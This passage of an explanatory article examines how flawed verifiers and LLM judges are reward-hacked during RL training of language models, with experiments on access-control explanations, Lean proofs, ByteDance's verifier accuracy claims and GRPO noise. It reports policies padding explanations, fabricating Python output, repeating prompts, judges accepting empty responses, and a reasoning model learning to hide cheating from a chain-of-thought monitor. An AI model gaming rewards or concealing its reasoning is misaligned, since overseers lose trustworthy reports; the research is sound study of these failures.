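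The Qwen verifier had resisted an earlier attack, in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. The best string raised the small Skywork verifier's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, but no string raised the Qwen verifier's score above its starting value of 0.658. However, the search could only add text to a flawed solution, so the mistake remained and still lowered the minimum step score, whereas the policy could leave the solution out. One warning sign had appeared in the tests on fixed solutions, where deleting the entire question lowered the Qwen verifier's score by only 0.07 on average.

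*Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) also reported step scores that rose with no improvement at the task. The paper trained models that refine a whole response over several passes, so the problem is not specific to the usual language models, which write from left to right.

### When a program can grade the reasons

These experiments all used correct answers as the oracle, because no program can measure exactly how sound a piece of mathematical reasoning is. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can grade the reasons themselves.

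The task is to explain access-control decisions. A list of rules determines whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, such as sending an email, based on ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, receives the request, the rules and the decision, and has to explain the decision in two to four sentences.

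A set of features is a minimal sufficient reason if it settles the decision whatever the other features are, and no smaller part of it would. The program finds every such set and compares them with the features the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever one it covers best. The true reward combines them:

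F<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It also penalizes explanations that are too long or state the wrong decision. If three features determine the decision and the explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so F<sub>1</sub> is about 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made several worse verifiers by damaging the exact one. Before any training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher. Ties count as half an error, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

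A verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision had a selection error of 0.504, so it could not distinguish sound reasons from unsound ones at all. The prompt already contained the decision, and good and bad explanations alike repeated it. The result is therefore weaker evidence against final-answer checks in mathematics, where a policy has to find the answer and sound reasoning makes that more likely.

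A second flawed verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, so citing every feature always earned full marks. Its selection error was 0.208.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the policy for 150 steps against each verifier and recorded the exact reward beside the training reward. They tested the results on 96 requests under rule lists that the policy had not seen in training, where it had started with a true reward of 0.731. Two numbers in a cell come from two runs:

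| Verifier used as the reward | True reward after training | Features cited, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Exact, with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
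| Exact, with a language model identifying the cited features | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

In the first sufficiency run, the flawed verifier gave the final policy a score of 0.940, while the policy's true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to include irrelevant features in its explanations. The explanations also got slightly shorter, so a developer who watched only their length would have missed the change. The recall-only verifier had the same loophole and produced the same behaviour.

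The policy learned little from the decision-only verifier. Usually, all the rollouts in a group stated the right decision and got the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The policy's reasons were about as good at the end of training as at the start.

The good result with a language model is weak evidence about judges in general, because this model never had to assess whether an explanation's reasons were sound. It only identified which features the explanation cited, and the exact program did the rest of the checking.

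Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier. They fitted the formula

damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that produce an update. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that tend to overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that tend to underrate them. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, which gives a predicted damage of 0.207, compared with an actual 0.204. That is an impressive match, but they fitted the formula after the runs, to only 13 results.

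When the researchers repeated the work with different software and hardware, they got different constants for the formula, with β at 0.565 for overrating and 0.175 for underrating. Overrating was still more harmful, but they found the ratio too uncertain to estimate well. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten replication runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

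This experiment is small. No trained model had more than about 4 billion parameters, and several results come from a single run. The task, explaining a known decision, is also much easier than solving a problem. The "true" reward only counts the features an explanation cites, so it would give full marks to an explanation that listed the right ones, even if its argument were bad or missing.

Even F<sub>1</sub> can favour padding. On 80 requests governed by real, published access rules, the policy trained on sufficiency had the highest F<sub>1</sub> of any version, 0.779, against 0.728 for the model before any training. It cited nearly everything, which gave it a recall of 0.965 but a precision of only 0.702. The differences in F<sub>1</sub> are within the margin of error, but a developer looking only at F<sub>1</sub> would have had no reason to suspect reward hacking.

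### Checking a proof, and checking the check

*DeepSeekMath-V2* trained a policy against a verifier that grades whole proofs. Experts scored a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier received a reward for matching their scores.

The verifier also had to list the faults it found, but its reward did not depend on whether those faults were real. Given a flawed proof, the verifier could report a nonexistent error, score the proof 0 and still get the full reward. ByteDance's reward for its reasoning judge had the same weakness. A policy that learns from such false criticisms would get the right reward for that proof but no useful guidance on fixing it.

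Shao and colleagues trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, that reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's criticisms, then judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. They multiply the verifier's reward by this judgement, so inventing a fault lowers the reward even when the score is right.

With this addition, the meta-verifier's average rating of the quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. But the verifier had been trained to satisfy the meta-verifier, so by the standard of the earlier experiments, the higher ratings are a rise in training reward. An independent reader would have to assess the criticisms to show that they had improved as much as the ratings did.

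The policy has a similar incentive to be honest. It assesses each proof it writes, and about a quarter of its reward depends on how good that assessment is. It can therefore get more reward by admitting a gap than by claiming that a flawed proof is complete.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. In the last rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced the experts' labels. This addresses DeepSeek's earlier complaint that people can't label enough steps, but it relies on the two models to detect each other's mistakes. Repeated checks help with random errors but not with gaps of a kind that both models consistently miss.

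### Lean and the meaning of a statement

A formal proof removes the need for a learned verifier. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. One invalid step makes the whole proof fail, however persuasively it is worded, so there are no step scores to add or multiply.

But the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the translation can be wrong. Suppose a problem concerns whole numbers greater than 10, and a typo in the translation changes this to natural numbers less than 0. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that has nothing to do with the original problem.

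Translation errors can also make a true statement impossible to prove. Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, so that division always gives a result. The ordinary claim that 1/x is never zero is therefore false in Lean unless the translator specifies that x isn't zero. A policy asked to prove the statement without that condition could never earn the reward.

Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five Lean benchmarks, 398 of them confirmed by formal proof. Some of the faults made scores too high, including statements that were true for trivial reasons and loopholes in the testing code. Others made scores too low because nobody could prove the statements.

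They also describe a training method that uses Lean without reference answers. It takes the policy's most common answer to a problem, translates the claim that this answer is correct into Lean, and tries to prove it. In one comparison, the resulting policy averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 from rewards based on the true answers. But the pipeline's precision was 84.5 percent, so roughly one in six of the answers it certified was wrong. If the Lean kernel checked the proofs correctly, most of these errors must have come from the translation.

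A developer can reduce this risk by having people write and check the statements before training begins, so that the policy can't change what it has to prove. If the policy translates the problem instead, it could learn to choose a statement that is easier to prove than the original problem.

### Should a reward depend on the chain of thought?

Another objection to grading reasoning is that it can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Many models write a long private chain of thought before their final response, and researchers read it to find out what the model is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that cheated on coding tasks. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading the chain of thought. When the researchers penalised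 such plans in training, the reasoning model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

Rewarding reasoning for looking good can make it less informative. As of September 2026, OpenAI hides the chain of thought from graders.

The objection applies to most of the training experiments with step verifiers, because the verifier scored the same text in which the policy worked out its answer. Tiwari and colleagues' first policy learned to write elaborate mathematics that earned high scores but was almost always wrong. A developer who checked those solutions for problems would have been reading text that training had shaped to look convincing.

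A written proof is different because its value doesn't depend on how the model found it. If every step follows, the theorem is true, even if the model got the idea by luck and tidied the argument afterwards. A chain of thought is useful as evidence of how the model reached its answer, and it loses that value if training changes what the model will write there. Grading a finished proof while keeping the chain of thought out of the grader's input avoids the most direct form of this problem. But the same network writes both texts, so a habit learned in one could spread to the other.

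The proof itself can still be misleading if the grader is a learned model. The policy may be able to hide a gap in an argument just by writing a confident "clearly", which takes less mathematical ability than filling the gap. If the grader accepts both versions, the reward does not favor learning to write the complete proof. Lean would reject the version with the gap, so it is safe to reward a formal proof for passing the check, provided that the statement means what its author intended.

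## What a 99 percent accuracy figure measures

ByteDance published its 99 percent figure in two places. One is the technical report, *Seed1.5-Thinking*, dated 10 April 2025. The other is a blog post from four days later, ByteDance Seed's *ByteDance's Latest Thinking Model, Seed-Thinking-v1.5 Technical Details Disclosed* (2025), which summarises the report for a wider audience. The two descriptions of the verifiers don't match:

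| | Blog post | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Older verifier | "character matching" | A language model that judges whether two answers are equivalent |
| Newer verifier | "line-by-line comparison of reasoning steps" | A language model that writes out its reasoning while it compares two answers |
| Accuracy of the newer verifier | Over 99% on "training/test set" | Over 99% on training examples (approximate) and 99.3% on 456 selected cases |
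| Reward hacking | The aim is to "eliminate" it | The newer verifier makes it "more difficult" |

Both of ByteDance's verifiers judge final answers, although the post gives the impression that ByteDance replaced a string matcher with a step verifier. The post may be a loose translation, with "line-by-line" referring to the judge's own reasoning, which goes through numbered steps. In ByteDance's worked example, the judge's input contains the policy's final formula but none of the work behind it, so there were no reasoning steps to compare.

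The change from "more difficult" to "eliminate" is more serious, because ByteDance Seed gives no further evidence for the stronger word. The claim then spread to the press, where the technology site VentureBeat described the newer verifier as a step-by-step judge that "resists reward hacking".

### The accuracy table

These are all the accuracy figures that ByteDance gives for the two judges:

| Verifier | Training examples (approximate) | 456 human-labelled cases |
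|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier (older) | over 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier (newer) | over 99% | 99.3% |

The first column comes from training statistics. ByteDance doesn't say how many examples these cover, how many of the responses were correct, or who decided the right verdicts. If the newer judge learned from the same examples, its score on them is weaker evidence than a score on new examples. In that column, the older judge was already right more than 98 percent of the time. The gap between the judges could be tiny (98.9 and 99.1 percent) or nearly two points (98.1 and 99.9 percent).

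In the second column, the newer judge made 3 errors and the older one made 79. This column is better evidence than the first in one respect, because people labelled the cases. But ByteDance chose them from cases that the older judge could not handle consistently, which biases the comparison against that judge.

To see why, suppose two judges, A and B, each decide the same 10,000 cases. Each is unsure about 400 of them, where it is right half the time, and is always right about the rest, so both are 98 percent accurate. On a test made up of the 400 cases A is unsure about, A scores 50 percent. If B's difficulties are unrelated to A's, B is unsure about only 4 percent of these cases and scores 98 percent. A test made up of the cases B is unsure about would reverse the scores.

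*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises the same concern about language benchmarks. In its experiments, the results depended heavily on which model filtered the test questions. A filtered test can be unfairly hard for models closely related to the filtering model, and it may be unreliable for comparing models at all.

ByteDance's score of 99.3 percent on these cases is still good evidence that the newer judge can handle them, because comparisons that are hard for one judge are usually hard for others. But the difference of 16.6 points applies only to cases chosen because the older judge was weak on them, so it isn't an estimate of how much better the newer judge would be on a normal batch of responses.

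Three errors in 456 cases are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The observed rate is 0.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.9 percent. If the true rate were 1.9 percent, samples of this size would contain almost nine errors on average, but about one in 40 would contain three or fewer. The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling cases of this kind, and other kinds could have a higher or lower error rate.

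### One accuracy, several false-positive rates

Accuracy combines two kinds of error that have different effects on training. Here are three invented verifiers judging the same 1,000 responses, of which 900 are correct:

| Verifier | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 99% | 0% |
| Lenient | 0 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 99% | 10% |
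| Accepts everything | 0 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90% | 100% |

The lenient verifier is 99 percent accurate even though it accepts a tenth of the wrong answers. If 990 of the 1,000 responses were correct, the verifier that accepts everything would be 99 percent accurate too.

ByteDance doesn't report how many of its 456 cases were correct answers. Suppose 400 were. With 99.3 percent accuracy, the judge could have accepted 3 of the 56 wrong answers, or 5.4 percent, if all three of its errors were false positives, or none if all three were false negatives.

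Real verifiers can differ just as much. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which one reward model accepted 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. On an even mix of correct and wrong answers, those rates would give accuracies of about 79 and 75 percent. The tests used different data, so this isn't a fair comparison, but a reader couldn't tell from the two accuracies that the judge accepted wrong answers about 17 times as often as the reward model.

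### When correct answers are rare

Suppose that ByteDance's judge has the same error rate in both directions, so that it accepts 1 percent of wrong answers and rejects 1 percent of correct ones. Its accuracy is then 99 percent on any mix of responses. Its precision still falls as correct responses become rarer. For 10,000 responses:

| Share of responses that are correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
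|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 990 | 90 | about 92% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |

In the last row, half of the rewards go to wrong answers. This could easily happen on hard problems early in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, for example, Qwen2.5-7B was correct in only 0.3 percent of its attempts at AIME 2024 before training. At that rate, the same judge would have a precision of about 23 percent.

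The error rates may also be higher on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 0.6 percent of correct responses to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter. A judge with a reference answer should do much better, but its error rate could also rise with difficulty, and a single average would not show this.

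### What happens within a group

Under GRPO, the effect of a false positive depends on the rest of the group. Take a problem that is too hard for the policy, with 16 wrong rollouts. (ByteDance doesn't give its group size, but 16 is the number in *DeepSeek-R1*.) If the judge accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one is

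1 − 0.99<sup>16</sup> ≈ 15 percent

The verifier usually accepts just one wrong answer, which then has an advantage of about 3.9. Without that mistake, ByteDance's filter would have removed the problem from the batch. Out of 1,000 groups like this, about 150 would train the policy toward a wrong answer, and the other 850 would have no effect on it.

False negatives similarly distort updates on easy problems. If all 16 rollouts are correct and the judge rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of about −3.9, while the others get about +0.26 each. The update then strongly discourages a correct answer on a problem that the filter would otherwise have removed.

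These numbers assume that the training algorithm is GRPO and that errors are independent. ByteDance describes techniques for training with a separate value network, which would give different advantages. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a rule-based checker's errors tend to cluster within a group, although this may partly reflect the difficulty of the problems. In the extreme case, a judge with the same 1 percent error rate would accept all 16 wrong rollouts in one group out of 100 and none in the other 99. Every advantage would then be zero, so under GRPO these false positives would have no effect on the policy, whereas independent errors at the same rate would affect 15 percent of the groups.

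### Errors in a whole training run

ByteDance's training set has 100,000 problems in mathematics and science. If the policy writes 16 rollouts for each problem, one pass through the set requires 1.6 million verdicts. An error rate of 1 percent would produce 16,000 wrong rewards, and the older judge's rate of up to 2 percent could produce as many as 32,000. Further passes would add more. *Seed1.5-Thinking* is unclear about which judge supplied the rewards, so either rate could apply.

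The 16,000 errors could be scattered over nearly all kinds of problem, or they could all come from the same 1,000 problems because the judge mishandles one form of answer. They could also all occur on responses containing a phrase that the judge tends to accept. The overall accuracy is the same in each case, but the effects on training can be very different.

The total also leaves out mistakes in the reference answers. A judge can compare two answers perfectly and still give the wrong reward if the reference is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, contain errors. To find bad references, ByteDance had strong models answer each question and flagged the reference if the models agreed on a different answer or needed very little reasoning. Human experts then checked the flagged questions. This should have removed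 many bad references, but ByteDance doesn't report how many remained.

### The tests that are missing

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of things that researchers should report about a verifier. Here is how ByteDance's published results compare with some of the items:

| Recommended | Published by ByteDance |
|---|---|
| False-positive and false-negative rates, tested separately | A single accuracy per verifier and test |
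| Error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training | One approximate training figure per verifier |
| Tests with deliberately misleading answers | None |
| An oracle reward recorded beside the training reward | None |

ByteDance's report omits the last two items on the list, which are the most relevant to reward hacking, so the claim about hacking lacks direct support. It would be unfair to blame ByteDance for not following the list, because the list appeared 18 months later and the report covers a whole model, with only about a page on its verifiers.

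Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, show how much an ordinary accuracy test can miss. They gave judges ten responses that contain no answer at all, such as a colon, a blank space, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Thought process:". The judges had the reference answers, so they should have rejected every one. The table compares the results, averaged over five sets of questions, with the same judges' accuracy on a public test of 2,000 ordinary responses:

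| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |

All five accuracies are within one percentage point of each other, but the judges accept anywhere from almost none to two thirds of empty responses. Researchers trained the first two models specifically as judges. Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM on the training data for Multi-sub RM plus 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled as wrong.

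The 66.8 percent seems to contradict *From Accuracy to Robustness*, where the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted only 1.2 percent of nonsensical answers. The main reason is probably that this study left the question out of the prompt for judges without special training, while Zhao and colleagues normally included it. When they removed it, the Qwen model's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on grade-school problems and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on competition mathematics, but stayed at 50.1 percent on a set of open-ended questions. An accuracy or error rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt. ByteDance's older judge, at least, has the question in its prompt.

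Zhao and colleagues tested whether written reasoning protects these judges by asking for it and taking a majority vote over five attempts. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted fewer empty responses, 50.9 percent instead of 66.8, but the 7-billion-parameter version accepted many more, 40.4 percent instead of 12.6. Unlike ByteDance's judge, these models weren't trained to reason about whether two answers match, so the result doesn't refute ByteDance's claim that reasoning makes hacking harder. It does mean that the claim needs a separate test. A judge that is 99 percent accurate on ordinary responses could accept nearly all of these empty ones or nearly none.

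Researchers can test only the misleading answers they think of, but a policy may find others. An oracle reward would have caught those. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, an oracle reward exposed the weakness of the fine-tuned judge, even though that judge had scored better on the fixed test. ByteDance may have run similar checks internally, but it published none.

### What the figure supports

ByteDance's evidence is much stronger for a different claim, which is that the newer judge rejects far fewer correct answers because of their form. The worked example in *Seed1.5-Thinking* shows the kind of answer involved. The problem concerns sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three neighbouring digits are all different, and asks for a formula for f(n), the number of such sequences of length n. The reference answer defines each value from the two before it:

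f(1) = 3, f(2) = 9, f(n) = 2f(n − 1) + f(n − 2)

The policy's answer gives the value directly:

f(n) = (3/2) × ((1 + √2)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − √2)<sup>n</sup>)

The two answers look different but are equivalent. For example, both give 21 when n is 3. The older judge rejected the policy's answer. The newer one checked that the formula gives 3 and 9 for the first two values, then showed that it obeys the reference's rule for all later ones, which is enough to prove that the answers match. String matching would fail here. A checker that subtracts one expression from another would also fail, because the reference isn't a single expression. The policy's answer was arguably better than the reference, since the question called for an explicit formula.

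ByteDance's other example, 2<sup>19</sup> and 524288, is also a correct answer in an unexpected form. If most of the 456 cases were like these, the drop from 79 errors to 3 came mainly from fewer false negatives.

The 99 percent figure also suggests that the judge rejects fewer correct answers than Math-Verify. Suppose half of the 1.6 million responses are correct. Even if all 16,000 of the judge's errors were false negatives, it would reject only 2 percent of the 800,000 correct answers. Math-Verify rejected about 7 percent of correct answers on average across the four mathematics datasets in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which would be 56,000 here. The comparison is rough because the problems and policies were different, but the judge would probably reward at least 40,000 more correct answers.

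By the same arithmetic, the judge would accept at most 2 percent of the wrong answers in that batch. This limit is less likely to last, because training rewards the policy for writing more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts. The policy has no such incentive to write correct answers in forms that the judge rejects.

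## What verifier errors do during training

The number of wrong answers a verifier rewards during training depends on what causes its errors. In the simplest case, the errors are random, and nothing the policy writes makes them more likely.

### Random errors

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A verifier with random errors accepts near misses and gibberish equally often, so no kind of wrong answer gets the policy more reward on average than any other.

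Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with these errors. Take one problem, and let p be the share of rollouts that are wrong. Correct rollouts earn the reward at the true-positive rate (TPR, another name for recall), and wrong ones earn it at the false-positive rate (FPR). On average, a correct rollout earns more than a wrong one by

J = TPR − FPR

Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often. A verifier that errs 1 percent of the time in each direction has a J of 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98.

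GRPO's advantage formula divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, σ, so the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts differ by J/σ. The update also depends on how mixed the rollouts are, because a policy that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong gives GRPO little to compare. In the simplest version of the theory, the wrong share changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

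where η is the learning rate. Everything in this formula except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, the wrong share shrinks towards zero. If J is negative, wrong responses take over. If J is zero, the reward pushes the policy in no direction at all. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

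With a J of 0.98, verifier errors slow learning only slightly for most of training. The policy learns 98 percent as fast as it would with a perfect verifier when half the rollouts are wrong, and about 95 percent as fast when a tenth are wrong. The errors matter more near the end. When only 1 percent of rollouts are wrong, the policy learns 70 percent as fast, though few training runs get that far. A perfect verifier would give almost every rollout the same reward at that point, so σ would be small, and dividing by it would leave a large gap between the rewards for right and wrong rollouts. Random rejections of correct answers make σ larger and narrow that gap.

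To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped some of the test results at random. They did five runs for each setting, with eight rollouts per problem and 1,410 steps per run. The model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training:

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
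| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is very clear. A verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss wiped out nearly everything the model could do. (The training software gave no reward to responses that ran past the length limit, which may have made this collapse worse.)

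The evidence that noise doesn't change the final result ("not fate") is weaker. Every noisy run finished below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues stopped training too early to find out whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because false positives slow learning more than false negatives do when most rollouts are wrong. According to the formula, on a problem where 87 percent of rollouts are wrong, the policy learns about 2.3 times as fast from the verifier that rejects 70 percent of correct programs as from the one that accepts 70 percent of wrong programs.

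### Where the theory of random errors runs out

Gupta and Joshi cite a study that fits the theory well for one model but not for another. The study flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, which gives a J of 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were flipped. Its J was 0.4, so the theory predicts that it should have learned faster than the Qwen model.

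The formula above also leaves out the penalty that many GRPO runs apply when the policy moves away from its reference copy. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the wrong share stops falling once the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy settles with more wrong answers, and further training doesn't help. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain a study in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study also left out GRPO's clipping rule, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

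So random errors can do more than slow training down. Still, an error rate of 1 percent is far below any rate tested in these experiments, and if ByteDance's judge erred at random, its errors would do little harm.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used a verifier that was perfect except for one planted error at a time. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. A computer can generate endless new problems like this and calculate the answers exactly, so the researchers could record the oracle reward for every rollout. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 problems with four rollouts each. These are the models' accuracies on 500 new problems:

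| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
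| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper sorts the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and false negatives mostly caused delay. When the verifier rejected answers with the LaTeX marker, the policy stopped using the marker and carried on learning. (The OLMo model that lost half its correct answers at random was still 13.5 points behind at the end, so "delay" is a generous word for that run.)

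In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included almost every correct answer. The Qwen model switched to Chinese. The OLMo model stayed in English but repeated words in a way that kept the language detector from identifying its answers as English. Both models then got better at arithmetic.

The policy stopped improving when the verifier accepted approximate answers. By about step 50, almost every rollout was close enough to earn the reward. Groups in which every rollout was rewarded provided no training signal, even though many of the answers were still wrong. Accepting responses that contained "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy opened with "Certainly!" and then did the sum as usual, mostly correctly, but the rewards no longer trained it to do better.

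When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the policy learned to write what looked like a Python program, make up its output and give that as the boxed answer. For example, it answered −33.054 to 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637. The same Qwen model that reached 85.6 percent with an accurate verifier finished at 0.6 percent with this one, far below where it started. The false-positive rate was very low when training began because the untrained model seldom wrote "python".

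A test of these verifiers on the untrained model's responses would have ranked them in the wrong order. The verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a huge error rate, but it lowered the Qwen model's score by 3.4 points, compared with 85 points for the verifier that accepted wrong answers only if they contained one unusual word.

The same problem showed up more clearly when the verifier accepted approximate answers on only one side of the right answer, which halved the original window. This verifier made strictly fewer errors to begin with, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided window rewards the policy for consistently guessing too high or too low.

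These outcomes held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, the errors are artificial, such as accepting everything that contains the word "python", which no real verifier does.

### Why one word stalls a policy and another ruins it

A policy usually learns the kind of response in which a trigger word tends to appear, rather than the word alone. "Certainly" comes with ordinary worked solutions, while "python" comes with code that the model can't run.

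*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* measures this with what it calls the conditional advantage of a trigger. This is the average advantage, calculated from the true verdicts, of the untrained model's rollouts that contain the trigger. A positive value means rollouts with the trigger are better than average. Suppose a group has one correct rollout, with an advantage of 1.73, and three wrong ones with −0.58 each. If the trigger appears in the correct rollout and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about 0.58. If it appears only in wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

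The researchers then used about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Share correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

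The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. The policy wrote "add 776.7711 to the result" at every opportunity, which is harmless, and stopped improving once all its outputs passed the verifier. Rewarding "Reason step by", which is part of the prompt's instructions, taught the policy to repeat the prompt over and over instead of answering.

"Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by", but it was less common, and training removed it before it could spread. The policy learned to solve the problems almost as well as it would have with an accurate verifier. The outcome therefore depends on both the quality of the responses that contain a trigger and how common those responses are at the start of training.

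A verifier error can't affect a policy that never produces the output that triggers it. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were accurate. Other triggers are hard to produce. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30 percent, and the error only delayed training.

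### A policy with two habits

A verifier error that is rare at first can come to dominate training. Suppose, for example, that a policy produces only two kinds of output. One is an honest attempt, which is correct 40 percent of the time and which the verifier always judges correctly, so its average reward is 0.4. The other is a particular worthless output that the verifier always accepts, so its reward is 1. At the start, the worthless output makes up 0.1 percent of rollouts, which is about one every two training steps at 512 rollouts per step.

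Let x be the share of the worthless output. A simple growth rule, which biologists use for competing species and which Rad and colleagues derive for a version of GRPO that penalises large changes, is that the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x) rises at a rate equal to the difference in reward. Here the difference is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. The log-odds start at ln(0.001/0.999), or −6.91, and reach zero when the output makes up half of all rollouts, which takes

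6.91 / 0.6 ≈ 11.5 units of time

Reaching 99 percent, where the log-odds are 4.60, takes (6.91 + 4.60)/0.6, or about 19.2 units. The length of a unit depends on the learning rate.

| Time | Worthless output | Average reward | Correct responses | Verifier's accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.40 | 40% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.41 | 39% | 98% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.57 | 28% | 71% | 0.60 |
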